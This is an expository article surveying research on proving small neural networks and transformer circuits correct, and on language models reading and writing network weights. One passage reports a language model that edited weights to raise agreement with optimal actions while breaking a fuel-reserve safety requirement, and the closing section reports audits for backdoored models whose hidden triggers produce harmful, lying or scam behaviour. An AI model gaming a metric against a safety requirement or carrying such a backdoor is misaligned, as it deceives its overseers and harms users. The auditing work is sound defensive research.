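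The language model had written these networks in earlier work, and the tasks were familiar. For a fairer trial, a program generated 30 new specifications with random tables: ten check-digit schemes, ten routing tables, five calendars and five tax schedules. A fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote each network. It was not allowed to run the network or fit any weights, and only its first submission counted.

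All 25 check-digit, routing and calendar networks were certified exact. In one float32 run, the five tax networks were within $0.11 of the right tax at every whole dollar up to $2 million, which met the $1 tolerance the researchers had set beforehand. None was exact to the cent, and the researchers could prove for only one that the error stays below $1 in every order of summation. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, met the same standards on 23 of the 30 networks, and on 25 when it had more time to reason and could run its scripts. Most of its failures were on calendar networks.

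The prompt in Claude's sessions hinted at a good design by mentioning a table for each digit as an example of permitted arithmetic. The specifications were new instances of well-known kinds of task, so the trial rules out that Claude recalled a particular network, but not that it already knew techniques for such tasks.

### What random tests missed

A certificate can settle whether a network is exact, so researchers can also use it to grade tests. Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing, where they plant faults in a program and count how many their tests find. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made 200 altered copies of each of four networks, changing one weight in each copy by setting it to zero, adding or subtracting 1, or reversing its sign. The certificates showed that 567 of the 800 copies were no longer exact. A test with 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of those.

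| Network | Copies that were no longer exact | Missed by random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 186 | 0 |
| Day of week | 172 | 1 |
| Packet routing | 158 | 29 |
| Luhn rule | 51 | 12 |

Random tests worked well when a changed weight affected many inputs. But in the routing network, one ReLU may serve a single route that covers a tiny part of the address space. If a route fixes 20 bits, only about one address in a million belongs to it, so 20,000 random addresses have about a 2% chance of including one. Some Luhn totals are far rarer. For example, only the number made of sixteen zeros has a total of 0. A tester who knew the routing table could pick an address from every route.

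A change that raises a network's test score can also make it break a safety requirement. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Dennis Gross (2026) had language models write networks that choose actions in small simulated environments. A program called Storm then checked every state each network could reach and computed the probability that the network met a stated requirement. In one run, a language model edited a network's weights so that its choices would match a list of optimal actions more often. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the network no longer met its safety requirement to keep a reserve of fuel. After seeing Storm's result, the language model repaired the network in one round.

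### The same architectures, trained

For ten of the tasks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks of the same design with gradient descent. They tried several learning rates, the width of the written network and usually four times that width, and training with and without weight decay, then ran the best combination from three random starts. The comparison is uneven because the language model was given the rule and the trained networks were given only examples of it, but it shows what the networks fail to learn from examples alone.

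| Task | Training data | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luhn rule | 10.2 million card numbers | New card numbers | 49.3–51.0% (chance: 50%) |
| Day of week | Dates from 1900 to 2099 | The other six centuries | 6.7–15.4% (chance: 14.3%) |
| Roman numerals | 1 to 999 | 1,000 to 3,999 | 0% |
| Maze distances, four times as wide | Mazes up to 10 × 10 | 10 × 10 | 98.6–99.7% of cells |
| Maze distances, four times as wide | Mazes up to 10 × 10 | 30 × 30 | At most 0.15% of cells |
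| 8-bit addition | 1% of all inputs | Unseen inputs | 42.2–54.5% |
| Chess: is the king in check? | 20,000 positions | 20,000 positions | 88.9–89.1% |
| Packet routing | 3,000 packets | 200,000 packets | 98.2–98.5% |
| Sudoku checker | A steady supply of new grids | Valid grids and five kinds of invalid ones | 100% |

In the trial runs, the day-of-week networks with the best settings scored 100.0% on held-out dates between 1900 and 2099, the centuries they were trained on. They would have looked perfect to anyone who tested them only on those centuries.

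On Sudoku, by contrast, every trained network scored 100% on every kind of grid. The researchers had earlier believed that gradient descent could not find the rule, and they withdrew that claim. Their shorter trial runs had been misleading, with a best score of about 60% after 8,000 training steps, whereas the final runs lasted 30,000. They tested each trained network on 12,000 grids but did not certify any of them, because the template that certifies the written network doesn't fit trained weights.

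### Which failures have a theorem behind them

The date network has a separate input for each century, and in training only the inputs for the 1900s and 2000s were ever nonzero. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. If that input is 0 in every example, the change is always 0, and the weight keeps its random starting value (or shrinks towards zero, if there is weight decay). Training on more dates from the same two centuries wouldn't change this. After 2,000 training steps without decay, the researchers found the six groups of weights for unseen centuries unchanged.

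The encoding might have been at fault, so a further test gave the century as a single number, which was active throughout training. Accuracy on the other centuries fell to between 0.6% and 2.9%. If two rules agree on all the training data, a learner produces the same network for both, and that network must be wrong about at least one of them wherever they differ. Suppose two tax schedules are identical up to $600,000 and one charges two percentage points more above that. At $1.6 million they differ by $20,000, so any learner trained only on incomes up to $500,000 must be off by at least $10,000 on average for one of the two, though the theorem doesn't determine which.

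Luhn fails for another reason. Suppose someone knows 15 digits of a random 16-digit card number. Exactly one value of the missing digit makes the number valid, so the chance that it is valid is still one in ten, whichever 15 digits are known. Fewer than 16 digits therefore give no hint of whether the number is valid, and a learner that builds up a rule from partial successes has nothing to start from.

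Bhattacharjee and colleagues extended this to a family of Luhn-like rules, which differ in the positions whose digits they double. The covariance between the verdicts of two such rules, if the rules agree in at least one position, is

0.05 × 0.2ᵏ,

where k is the number of positions in which they differ. For k = 8 this is about one ten-millionth, compared with a variance of 0.09 for each rule's own verdicts. As a result, the gradients barely depend on which rule labelled the data, and the difference shrinks exponentially as the numbers get longer. This is a theorem about the family and about uniformly random digits. It doesn't strictly imply that training must fail on the one fixed Luhn rule, and the researchers say only that the failure is consistent with it. They also trained on uniformly random digits, and the networks still did no better than chance.

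No theorem accounts for the other failures in the table. In Roman numerals below 1,000, the letter M never comes first, but it does occur in CM for 900, so this failure is not another case of an input that training never switches on. The training sets for chess, routing and 8-bit addition may have been too small. Earlier networks trained on ten to a hundred times more routing data reached 100%.

Not every network trained on small mazes fails on large ones. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 9 × 9 mazes, and these networks solved mazes as large as 201 × 201 with high success rates. They gave the network a fresh copy of the maze at every round, and during training they often restarted it from a half-finished solution so that it could not learn steps tied to a particular round.

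Even so, success on larger mazes doesn't show that a network has learned a correct method. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* that one of these networks solved every test maze up to 99 × 99. The start was a dead end in all of those mazes, as in the training data. When they allowed the start to have several neighbouring cells, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes dropped to 72%. For the most part, the network behaved as if it were filling in dead ends until only the path remained, but filling in dead ends would have solved the mazes that the network failed on.

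### Why these proofs are cheap, and what they leave out

Exact verification of ReLU networks is hard in general, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that it remains hard even when every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Their proofs took about a minute or less because the written networks have few units that matter, and their weights are small whole numbers or short binary fractions. Lehmann found the same pattern when language models could design their own game-playing networks, where 93% of the parameters were exactly zero and 90% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. He calls such networks programs in network form.

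An ordinary program may be a better choice than such a network. In Lehmann's games, the four strongest language models wrote Python programs that solved 97 to 100% of unseen levels, but the best of them reached 56% when it had to set the weights of a fixed network. Networks of the same design that were trained on the levels the language models had been shown solved at most 11%. The written weights are also hard to train further, because random noise the size of one training update removed most of their success. Bhattacharjee and colleagues agree that a program is simpler for a rule that stands alone, but they see a use for written networks where a program can't take their place, such as on a chip built to run a network, in a model that combines learned and exact parts, or as a test case with a known answer.

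They certified no transformers, which they had left out of the study because compilers for them already exist. For example, *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a programming language of the same name and a compiler that turns its programs, including ones that add numbers of any length, into transformer weights. But the compiled transformer matches its program only up to numerical approximation. Softmax involves exponentials and division, whose results aren't always whole multiples of a power of two, so the float32 condition doesn't cover it.

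A network can be certified even if its specification is wrong. The language model wrote the thresholds of the 2024 tax schedule from memory, and the researchers had to check them against the tax authority's announcement because no proof about the network could have revealed an outdated figure. For the 30 new specifications, a session of the same model family that wrote the networks also wrote the reference solutions and the scoring program, so a misunderstanding that both shared could go unnoticed.

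The networks also output no warning when an input lies outside the certified domain. The date network returns a weekday for 30 February, and the Sudoku network classifies an unfinished grid as invalid. For each network, Bhattacharjee and colleagues list a check that takes little compute and can be run alongside it. For shortest paths, the check is to distrust any answer of 4,096, which may mean that the shortest path has that length, that it is longer, or that no path exists.

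### Trained networks that can be proved correct

Training can also produce a network that is provably correct on inputs of any size, if the design allows it. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2025), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained networks to carry out six textbook graph algorithms and proved that they do so on every graph.

Each node and edge can be in only a few states, and the network rounds to one of these after every step. In each step, every attention head of a node takes a message from exactly one neighbour instead of averaging over all of them. A node's next state therefore depends on a small number of combinations, few enough to check them all, however large the graph is. Edge lengths and other numbers stay in a separate channel. The network can use them to choose between neighbours only when the neighbours' states are equally important, and it can only copy them, add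 them or increase them by one.

Yandex Research's *Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning* illustrates the proof with breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node. Each node is either discovered or undiscovered. One first confirms from the weights that an undiscovered node always selects a message from a discovered neighbour over one from an undiscovered neighbour. One then runs the small state-updating network on each possible message to check that the node becomes discovered exactly when it should. If every step matches the algorithm, any sequence of steps does too.

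The networks were trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and scored 100% on graphs of up to 1,600. In the same comparison, an ordinary graph network running breadth-first search on graphs of that size labelled 98.5% of nodes correctly, but it labelled every node correctly in 0.0% of the graphs.

This success required showing the networks the correct state of every node and edge after every step of the algorithm during training, not just the correct final answers. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova withheld these intermediate states, no network learned breadth-first search perfectly. The best ones used their available states to number the nodes by distance from the start, and made errors once they ran out of states. Even when training includes all the intermediate states, it isn't guaranteed to produce a correct network, so each one has to be checked.

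Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, needed neither the intermediate states nor a check of every transition. They trained networks on the same task as the written shortest-path network, with a penalty for each non-zero weight. Carrying out K rounds of the standard algorithm takes a minimum number of non-zero weights, and their small set of training graphs cannot be solved with fewer. If the total loss is close enough to its minimum, the network can have no more non-zero weights than that. This forces it to have the structure of the algorithm, and the training graphs then fix the remaining values almost exactly.

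The result is a guarantee for graphs of every size. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, each K-round distance is correct to within a factor of 1 ± Rε, where R is the number of nodes in the training graphs reachable from their sources. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) gives a similar guarantee with only K + 1 training examples and a penalty that gradient descent can minimise directly. Nerem and colleagues' penalty, the number of non-zero weights, changes in jumps, so in their experiments they used the sum of the weights' absolute values instead.

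## A quote-closing circuit in a model the size of GPT-2

Researchers could prove these small networks correct because each did a single job that could be specified completely. A language model does too many things for a complete specification, but some parts of its behaviour are simple, such as closing a quotation with a double quotation mark if it opened with one. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) set out to prove from the parameters that a model does this correctly.

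The model is about the size of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and has the same 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Its final vector at the last position determines a score for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens. Somani's specification compares only the scores for the single and double quotation marks and treats the mark with the higher score as the model's decision, even though another token may score higher than both.

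The proofs concern a circuit, which here means a set of connections between the model's components. Running a circuit on its own means setting the contribution of every connection outside it to zero.

### Four properties

Somani checks four properties of a circuit over a stated domain of prompts:

- *Agreement.* On every prompt, the circuit makes the same decision as a short reference program.
- *Invariance.* Two prompts that differ only in ways that are irrelevant to the task get the same decision.
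- *Necessity.* For every connection in the circuit, there is at least one prompt on which deleting that connection changes the decision.
- *Robustness.* No sufficiently small disturbance to the final vector changes the decision.

Even if every component of a circuit is necessary in Somani's sense, a smaller part of the circuit may still work. In an example based on one in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a circuit has three components, which output the bits x, y and y, and it returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of y cancel, so the circuit returns x. Deleting any one component breaks the circuit, so all three are necessary, but deleting both copies of y leaves a smaller circuit that still works.

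Robustness follows from the margin between the two scores. Let r be the final vector. The score of a token t is

u_t · r + b_t,

where u_t is a list of weights for that token and b_t is a constant. Let y be the mark the circuit chooses, z the other mark, and m the margin by which y's score exceeds z's. Now add a disturbance to r that changes each entry by at most ε. Entry i can change the margin by at most ε times the difference between the two tokens' weights for that entry. In the worst case, every entry changes by the full ε in the harmful direction, and the margin falls by εS, where

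S = Σᵢ |u_y,i − u_z,i|.

The decision therefore stays the same under every such disturbance exactly when m > εS. The *certified radius*, m/S, is the size of the smallest disturbance that could reduce the margin to zero. If the weights differ by 2, −1 and 1 and the margin is 0.08, then S is 4 and the radius is 0.02.

A single division therefore covers infinitely many disturbances. This works only because the scores are weighted sums of the final vector's entries, which isn't true of an ordinary GPT-2.

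### Division and multiplication

GPT-2 normalises the final vector before it calculates the scores. It subtracts the average of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, so the effect of each entry depends on all the others. This step, called LayerNorm, also comes before every attention and feed-forward layer. Its square roots and divisions are hard for a solver to handle.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed layer normalisation from trained GPT-2 models of all four sizes with only a small increase in loss. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number in one normalisation step at a time, and retrained the model briefly after each replacement. Dividing by a fixed number is linear, so the neighbouring weights can absorb it.

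Somani first designed a piecewise-linear replacement for LayerNorm, but in one small model the verifier returned "unknown" for half of the inputs, although nobody found a wrong decision. Removing normalisation eliminated the "unknown" results. In the GPT-2-sized model, removing all 25 normalisation steps increased the loss by only 0.0087, to 3.2056.

Attention is harder to simplify because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, first to compute the scores and again to average vectors with the resulting weights. Somani had trained the model with piecewise-linear substitutes for softmax and for the activation function in the feed-forward layers, but these products remained. Somani therefore replaced the relevant heads with short programs that select positions by fixed rules about which tokens occur where. For any given prompt, the selection is then constant, and the rest of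 the head's computation is linear. The attention rules in Transformer Programs can also be printed as code, but they are learned in training, whereas Somani installed programs in an already trained model.

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) replaced heads on a larger scale. A language model wrote Python programs to imitate attention heads in GPT-2 and in larger models with up to about 3 billion parameters. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Hayes, Li and Andreas chose programs by how closely they matched the original attention patterns on average, whereas Somani accepted only programs that preserved the right decision on every prompt in the domain. A good average also doesn't guarantee that the programs are useful. In TinyLlama, one of the models they tested,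 replacing up to about a quarter of the heads with programs was no better than deleting them.

### Circuits that were almost exact

Somani first had to find a circuit to know which heads to replace. Somani used an automatic search to find circuits for quote closing and for a related task, choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket. After each of three rounds, Somani tested the circuits on new prompts, then added those prompts to the ones available for the next search.

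| Round | Prompts used to choose the circuits | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit right | Bracket circuit right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

A perfect score on 256 prompts can rule out only error rates above about 1.2%, by the 3/N rule, so the quote circuit's later mistake is not surprising. The bracket circuit got all 512 prompts right in round C, but only by keeping 340 connections and all 144 attention heads, so it hardly narrows down where in the model the computation happens.

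Both tasks require finding the opening symbol and copying its type. Somani therefore attributes the difference to how this particular model distributes the two behaviours, rather than to the difficulty of the tasks.

At that point, Somani stopped looking for a small circuit that would be exact on unseen prompts. The domain became the 1,280 prompts of round C, half for each kind of quotation mark, with none held back for testing. Work on the bracket task in this model also stopped there.

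### Retraining around the program

Somani had already tried installing programs in a model with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The model's quote circuit had three connections and its bracket circuit had six, and both had passed all four checks on 128 inputs each. After replacing the attention heads with programs, Somani retrained the model to restore its behaviour.

After plain retraining, the model's outputs were almost identical to the original ones, but it had learned to produce them without using the programs. Somani then changed the training objective to make each program individually important, and the mechanism moved to another head. A third objective penalised the model for succeeding without the programs, whether Somani removed them one at a time or together. After Somani also replaced the new head, training with this objective produced circuits that depended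 on the programs and passed all four checks.

The first retrained model would have scored perfectly on a test of its outputs. It would still have been wrong to read the installed program as an explanation of how the model closes quotations, even though the program was correct, was part of the model and described the model's behaviour accurately. Supporting a claim about mechanism also requires knowing what the model does without the program.

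In the GPT-2-sized model, even the third objective failed. After further training, the model was right on every prompt, but it was still right when Somani removed both programs. To check whether training had created this bypass, Somani deleted the two original heads from the model as it was before any program was installed. That model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 decisions right. So a backup route already existed for 98.1% of the prompts, and retraining only extended it to the other 24.

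Somani's remedy was to freeze every weight outside the program heads during calibration. The weights that were still trained affect the output only through those heads, so deleting the heads leaves exactly the same model before and after calibration. Calibration therefore cannot have created a new bypass. This follows from the design and needs no experiment, but the measurements agree with it, since the model without its program heads got 1,256 decisions right both before and after.

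Adjusting two numbers, one for the strength of each program head, made all 1,280 decisions correct. The final version instead retrained the heads' value and output matrices, which gave a slightly better perplexity than adjusting the two numbers did. Its perplexity was 25.57, compared with 24.67 before the programs were added.

### Three connections, 1,280 prompts

A new search on the calibrated model dropped one of the two program heads. The remaining circuit runs from the token embeddings through the first feed-forward layer and then a program head in the eighth layer to the scores.

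The verifier handles one prompt at a time, using exact fractions. It fixes the positions that the program selects, works out which linear piece each activation function is on, and reduces the circuit to a direct calculation of the two scores.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Proved on all 1,280 prompts |
| Invariance | Proved on all 1,280 prompts |
| Necessity | Deleting any one connection changes 640 decisions |
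| Robustness | Proved for ε = 0.01; the smallest certified radius is 0.01515 and the median is 0.0226 |

The whole check took 66.61 seconds. An earlier version, which left all the intermediate values as unknowns for the solver, took about 494 seconds just to set up the constraints for one prompt. At that rate, setting up the constraints for all 1,280 prompts would have taken about a week.

### What the proof adds to running the prompts

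Running the circuit on the 1,280 prompts is enough to establish that it agrees with the reference program. Agreement implies invariance, provided the reference program gives the same answer to prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways. Testing necessity means running the prompts again for each deleted connection. Somani acknowledges that enumeration is enough to compare the decisions, but argues that verification adds the other properties and an exact, checkable record. However, only robustness covers more cases than anyone could run, and it comes from the margin formula. In the final version, the solver's searches took no measurable time.

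The robustness result is also narrow because it covers only disturbances to the final vector, which need not correspond to any change in the prompt. When removing normalisation, Somani fixed the standard deviation near the output at about 0.3, so a disturbance of 0.01 is about 3% of the typical spread of the entries. The proof does not cover reworded prompts, and the solver had found a wrong answer on a short artificial input outside the list.

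The proof is about an altered copy of a model. Somani changed the attention formula and the activation function before training, then removed normalisation, installed a program and recalibrated its weights. Somani does not claim that the original heads followed the program, and concludes that "we must build the object we can verify". This is no drawback for someone who intends to use the altered copy, but for someone who uses the original, the proof shows at most that a model of this size can contain such a mechanism.

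A copy whose average score is similar to the original's isn't necessarily a safe substitute either. When Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation from GPT-2 XL, its loss barely changed on web text like that used to train the original. But on another collection of text, a very small number of passages raised its average loss to 130, compared with 2.4 for the original.

Even in the altered copy, the circuit is only part of the explanation, because the complete model still contains the backup route. The proof covers only the circuit running alone. As with most of the earlier proofs, the verified arithmetic is exact, whereas the running model rounds. The scores differed by at most about one part in 100 million, but Somani measured this difference rather than proving a limit on it.

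### Models trained with few connections

The verified circuit resembles one that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found without installing any program (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). The OpenAI team trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when all other components were fixed at their average values.

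The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first feed-forward layer responds to either kind of quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the output.

The nine connections in this circuit aren't comparable with Somani's three, because each of the nine is a single weight, while Somani's join whole components, one of which is a feed-forward layer with about 4.7 million weights. Gao and colleagues can therefore follow the calculation number by number, which nobody has done for Somani's circuit. They tested their circuit on examples but did not prove anything about it.

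Their understanding of another circuit did let them predict errors. That circuit averages a bracket signal over all the text so far to determine whether to close one list or two nested ones. They predicted that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did fail to close long nested lists properly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Somani used a solver to look for such errors in explanations of two circuits derived from this work. Because the circuits were hard to encode, the solver compared each proposed program with a small ReLU network trained to imitate the circuit. The program for quotation marks had matched every example in the data, but the solver found a three-symbol input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, on which the program and the circuit gave different answers. A successful proof by this method would apply to the small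 network rather than to the circuit.

On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of individual nonzero weights can also be explained, far more than in ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to reach the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models.

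A small circuit can also be misleading about the full model. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program reproduced the main findings and then ran the search on a nonsense task. The circuit had to continue a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when", instead of "he" and "she". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this more than 95% of the time, although the full model had never learned to do it. For a real task, the search often returned circuits that failed on a kind of sentence the full model usually got right. Like Somani's, these searches set deleted components to zero, and the researcher suspects that setting them to their average values would give more faithful circuits. Somani's proof makes no claim about an original model, so it does not depend on the circuit being faithful to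 one.

### Proofs about unmodified models

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says that researchers have so far addressed transformer verification only "sparingly". *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* finds circuits in small image networks without changing the networks' weights, and proves that each circuit stays close to the full network throughout a region of inputs. Circuits found by the usual sampling method had this property in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The circuits with proofs were only slightly larger, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find, instead of less than a second.

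In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two first-layer heads in the original GPT-2 small. An earlier study had found that these heads attend to an earlier copy of a repeated word. Zhang and colleagues took 60 sentences with a repeated name and tried to prove that each head's main target stays the same when every entry of the input vectors changes by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head and on only one sentence for the other. A failed proof does not show that the target can change, but for first-layer heads in general, the proofs succeeded in nearly all the cases where a search found no counterexample.

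These neighbourhoods are so small that the proofs don't cover any other sentence. Even changes two to four times as large are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The proofs also show only that a head's attention is stable, not that the model's output is correct. For deeper layers and the output, the method estimates one source of error from samples and multiplies that estimate by a safety factor. Zhang and colleagues found no counterexample in 450 cases, but the resulting bound is not proved.

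Other papers use the words "certified" and "verified" for different guarantees. *Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies that a search would return the same circuit after limited changes to its dataset, but does not guarantee that the circuit computes the right answer. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They call a circuit "verified" if deleting it stops this behaviour on every prompt in a reserved set and the circuit by itself produces the behaviour about as well as the full model does. Both are behavioural tests of an altered network, and they cover only the prompts in that set.

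## Language models that read another network's weights

People worked out the mechanisms behind the compact proofs by studying the weights. In autumn 2026, researchers began to give this work to language models. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 parameters of a small network as plain text and asked which computer game the network played. Astra had no tools, so it could not run the network or use a calculator. It correctly answered "Breakout" with 99% confidence.

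A language model's description of another network, based on inspecting its weights, may be correct, but it includes nothing that lets anyone else confirm it for every input. Exact verification produces a proof. If a sound checker accepts the proof, it is valid even if its author is unreliable.

Takehi and colleagues reported correct answers for four game networks and for three networks that each draw a shape. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, praised them for releasing complete logs but considered these few cases weak evidence. In their best-known result, Astra raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that this experiment used a different technique, because Astra wrote Python programs to analyse the model. Astra could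 also run the model up to 50 times.

### What the input layer gives away

Within days, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the game experiment. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they found that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named all four games in all three runs. When the team shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, which keeps the values but scrambles their positions, both models' accuracy fell to chance. The models' earlier correct answers had therefore come from the weights and not from guessing popular games.

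Without the shuffled-weights control, a confident guess can be mistaken for an interpretation of the weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named 11 of 28 games and shapes correctly, but it did about as well on shuffled weights, with 4 of 14. For seven of eight shuffled game networks, it answered "Pac-Man", with a median confidence of 80%. A few lucky runs can also mislead. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reported that a small open model gave a correct answer for each of three games. When Goworek and colleagues tested the same model, it was right in 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights.

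The networks were also unusually easy to read. Each one receives a 10 × 10 grid in five channels, labelled in the prompt with names such as "agent" and "obstacles". These 500 inputs feed 32 units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 parameters are weights that each correspond to a known cell and kind of object. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) plots the size of these weights with three lines of Python. In the plot for Breakout, the paddle's positions appear as a line along the bottom row. The weights for cells where an object never appears stay at their small starting values, for the same reason that the date network's weights for unseen centuries did not change during training.

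To test whether Astra could read more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles appear in nine holes and the agent must hit them. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in every run. For an earlier, less trained network that used only six holes, Astra found exactly those six. But it wrongly inferred that the agent catches a mole by stepping on it. The agent must instead choose the action that does nothing in other games. In the second game, Astra never identified a spaceship as the source of the bullets the agent had to dodge. In the third, Astra inferred in one run out of three that "up" and "down" must fire shots, since the agent never leaves its row. Goworek and colleagues note that an audit would need to catch this sort of behaviour.

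### A Breakout network rewritten as Python

Goworek and colleagues had much more success with a network that Astra had written, in which only about 4% of the weights are nonzero. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, working separately, to translate the network into Python. Both models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network.

The two translations describe the same mechanism. In the first layer, two units detect the ball's direction and four compute where it will come down. The second layer steers the paddle to that spot. Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Over 1,000 games, both programs and the network each averaged 502.9 points.

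This comparison is itself a behavioural test. If the 49,189 states were independent random draws, the program and the network could still disagree in up to about 6 of every 100,000 states, by the 3/N rule. States from the same game aren't independent, so that bound may be too low. The network's large weights are a better reason to expect agreement everywhere, because they switch its decision units fully on or off, as a rule in a program would, but this is still an argument from inspection.

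It looks feasible to prove that the network and the Python program agree on every possible board. Neither model found any connection from the bricks to the rest of the network, and a short script could confirm that all those weights are zero. The script could also check that the network uses only the paddle, the ball and the ball's trail. If it does, and if each of these occupies one cell, with the paddle always in the bottom row, at most 10 × 100 × 100 = 100,000 arrangements matter, about twice the number of states in the test. Running the network and the program on all of these arrangements and getting matching outputs would complete the proof.

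Trained networks are harder to translate. The trained Breakout network that Goworek and colleagues used for comparison has almost no zero weights, and half of its weights are smaller than 0.08.

### Right arithmetic, wrong pictures

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on networks whose inputs reveal much less. The model received image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, again as plain text and without tools, and had to work out what kind of images they classify.

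Claude's local arithmetic was often accurate. These networks store a running average of how much each internal signal varies. The average starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each training step, so if the signal varies little, three steps leave about 0.9³ = 0.729. Claude found values close to this and correctly inferred that training had stopped after about three steps.

Claude's conclusions about the images were much worse. It recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, but it also named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food, which have the same input size and number of outputs as the CIFAR-10 networks. It concluded that a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy had been trained on photographs of animals, and it labelled the output for trees "frog".

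One control showed that Claude took the class names from CIFAR-10's usual order, in which the vehicles are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which doesn't affect how well the network works. Claude correctly found that these four outputs now belonged together, but it still named them by the usual order, mistaking the automobile and the truck for a deer and a horse. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

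The shape of a network doesn't explain every guess, because Claude described networks of the same shape that had learned Japanese characters as reading greyscale strokes. Ahmed ran most of the experiments only once, with a single model, and acknowledges that following 125,000 numbers by hand may be too much for any reader in one reply. But correctly naming a famous dataset is weak evidence that a reader understood the weights.

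### Looking for a tampered model

Auditors would like to find hidden behaviour in a model without guessing the input that triggers it. Goworek and colleagues tested this with pairs of language models, one of which they had trained to misbehave. In some pairs, the models differed only in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. Astra could read the files but could not run any code.

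| What Astra had to pick out | Right choices |
|---|---|
| A model with harmful examples throughout its training data | 10 of 10 |
| A model with harmful examples added at the end of training | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter that makes a model lie or run scams | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with harmful behaviour behind a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of reasoning effort |

Guessing would produce at least 7 right choices out of 10 about 17% of the time, and at least 23 out of 32 about 1% of the time. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ten runs repeated one comparison and Astra relied on the same clue each time. It noticed that training had changed some rarely used tokens and took them for the trigger. The changes were probably a side effect of the harmful outputs. Astra did not identify a trigger or describe what the altered model did in any of the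 audits.

Takehi and colleagues got a similar result when they asked Astra which of two models flattered its users. Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. Once it could also see the models' attention patterns, it chose correctly for three out of three pairs, but Maier notes that guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

Language models with better tools do much better. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*, Moreira and Lumburovska (2026) let language models analyse weights in Python and, in some tasks, run the network being examined a limited number of times. A score of 0 matches a guess made without the weights, and 100 is perfect. The best reader, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 97 at identifying which model had a hidden trigger and 85 at naming the trigger phrase. So Astra's failures partly reflect the difficulty of reading millions of numbers as text. But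 even if a good reader finds no trigger, that does not prove there is none.

### Where the answer lies in the weights

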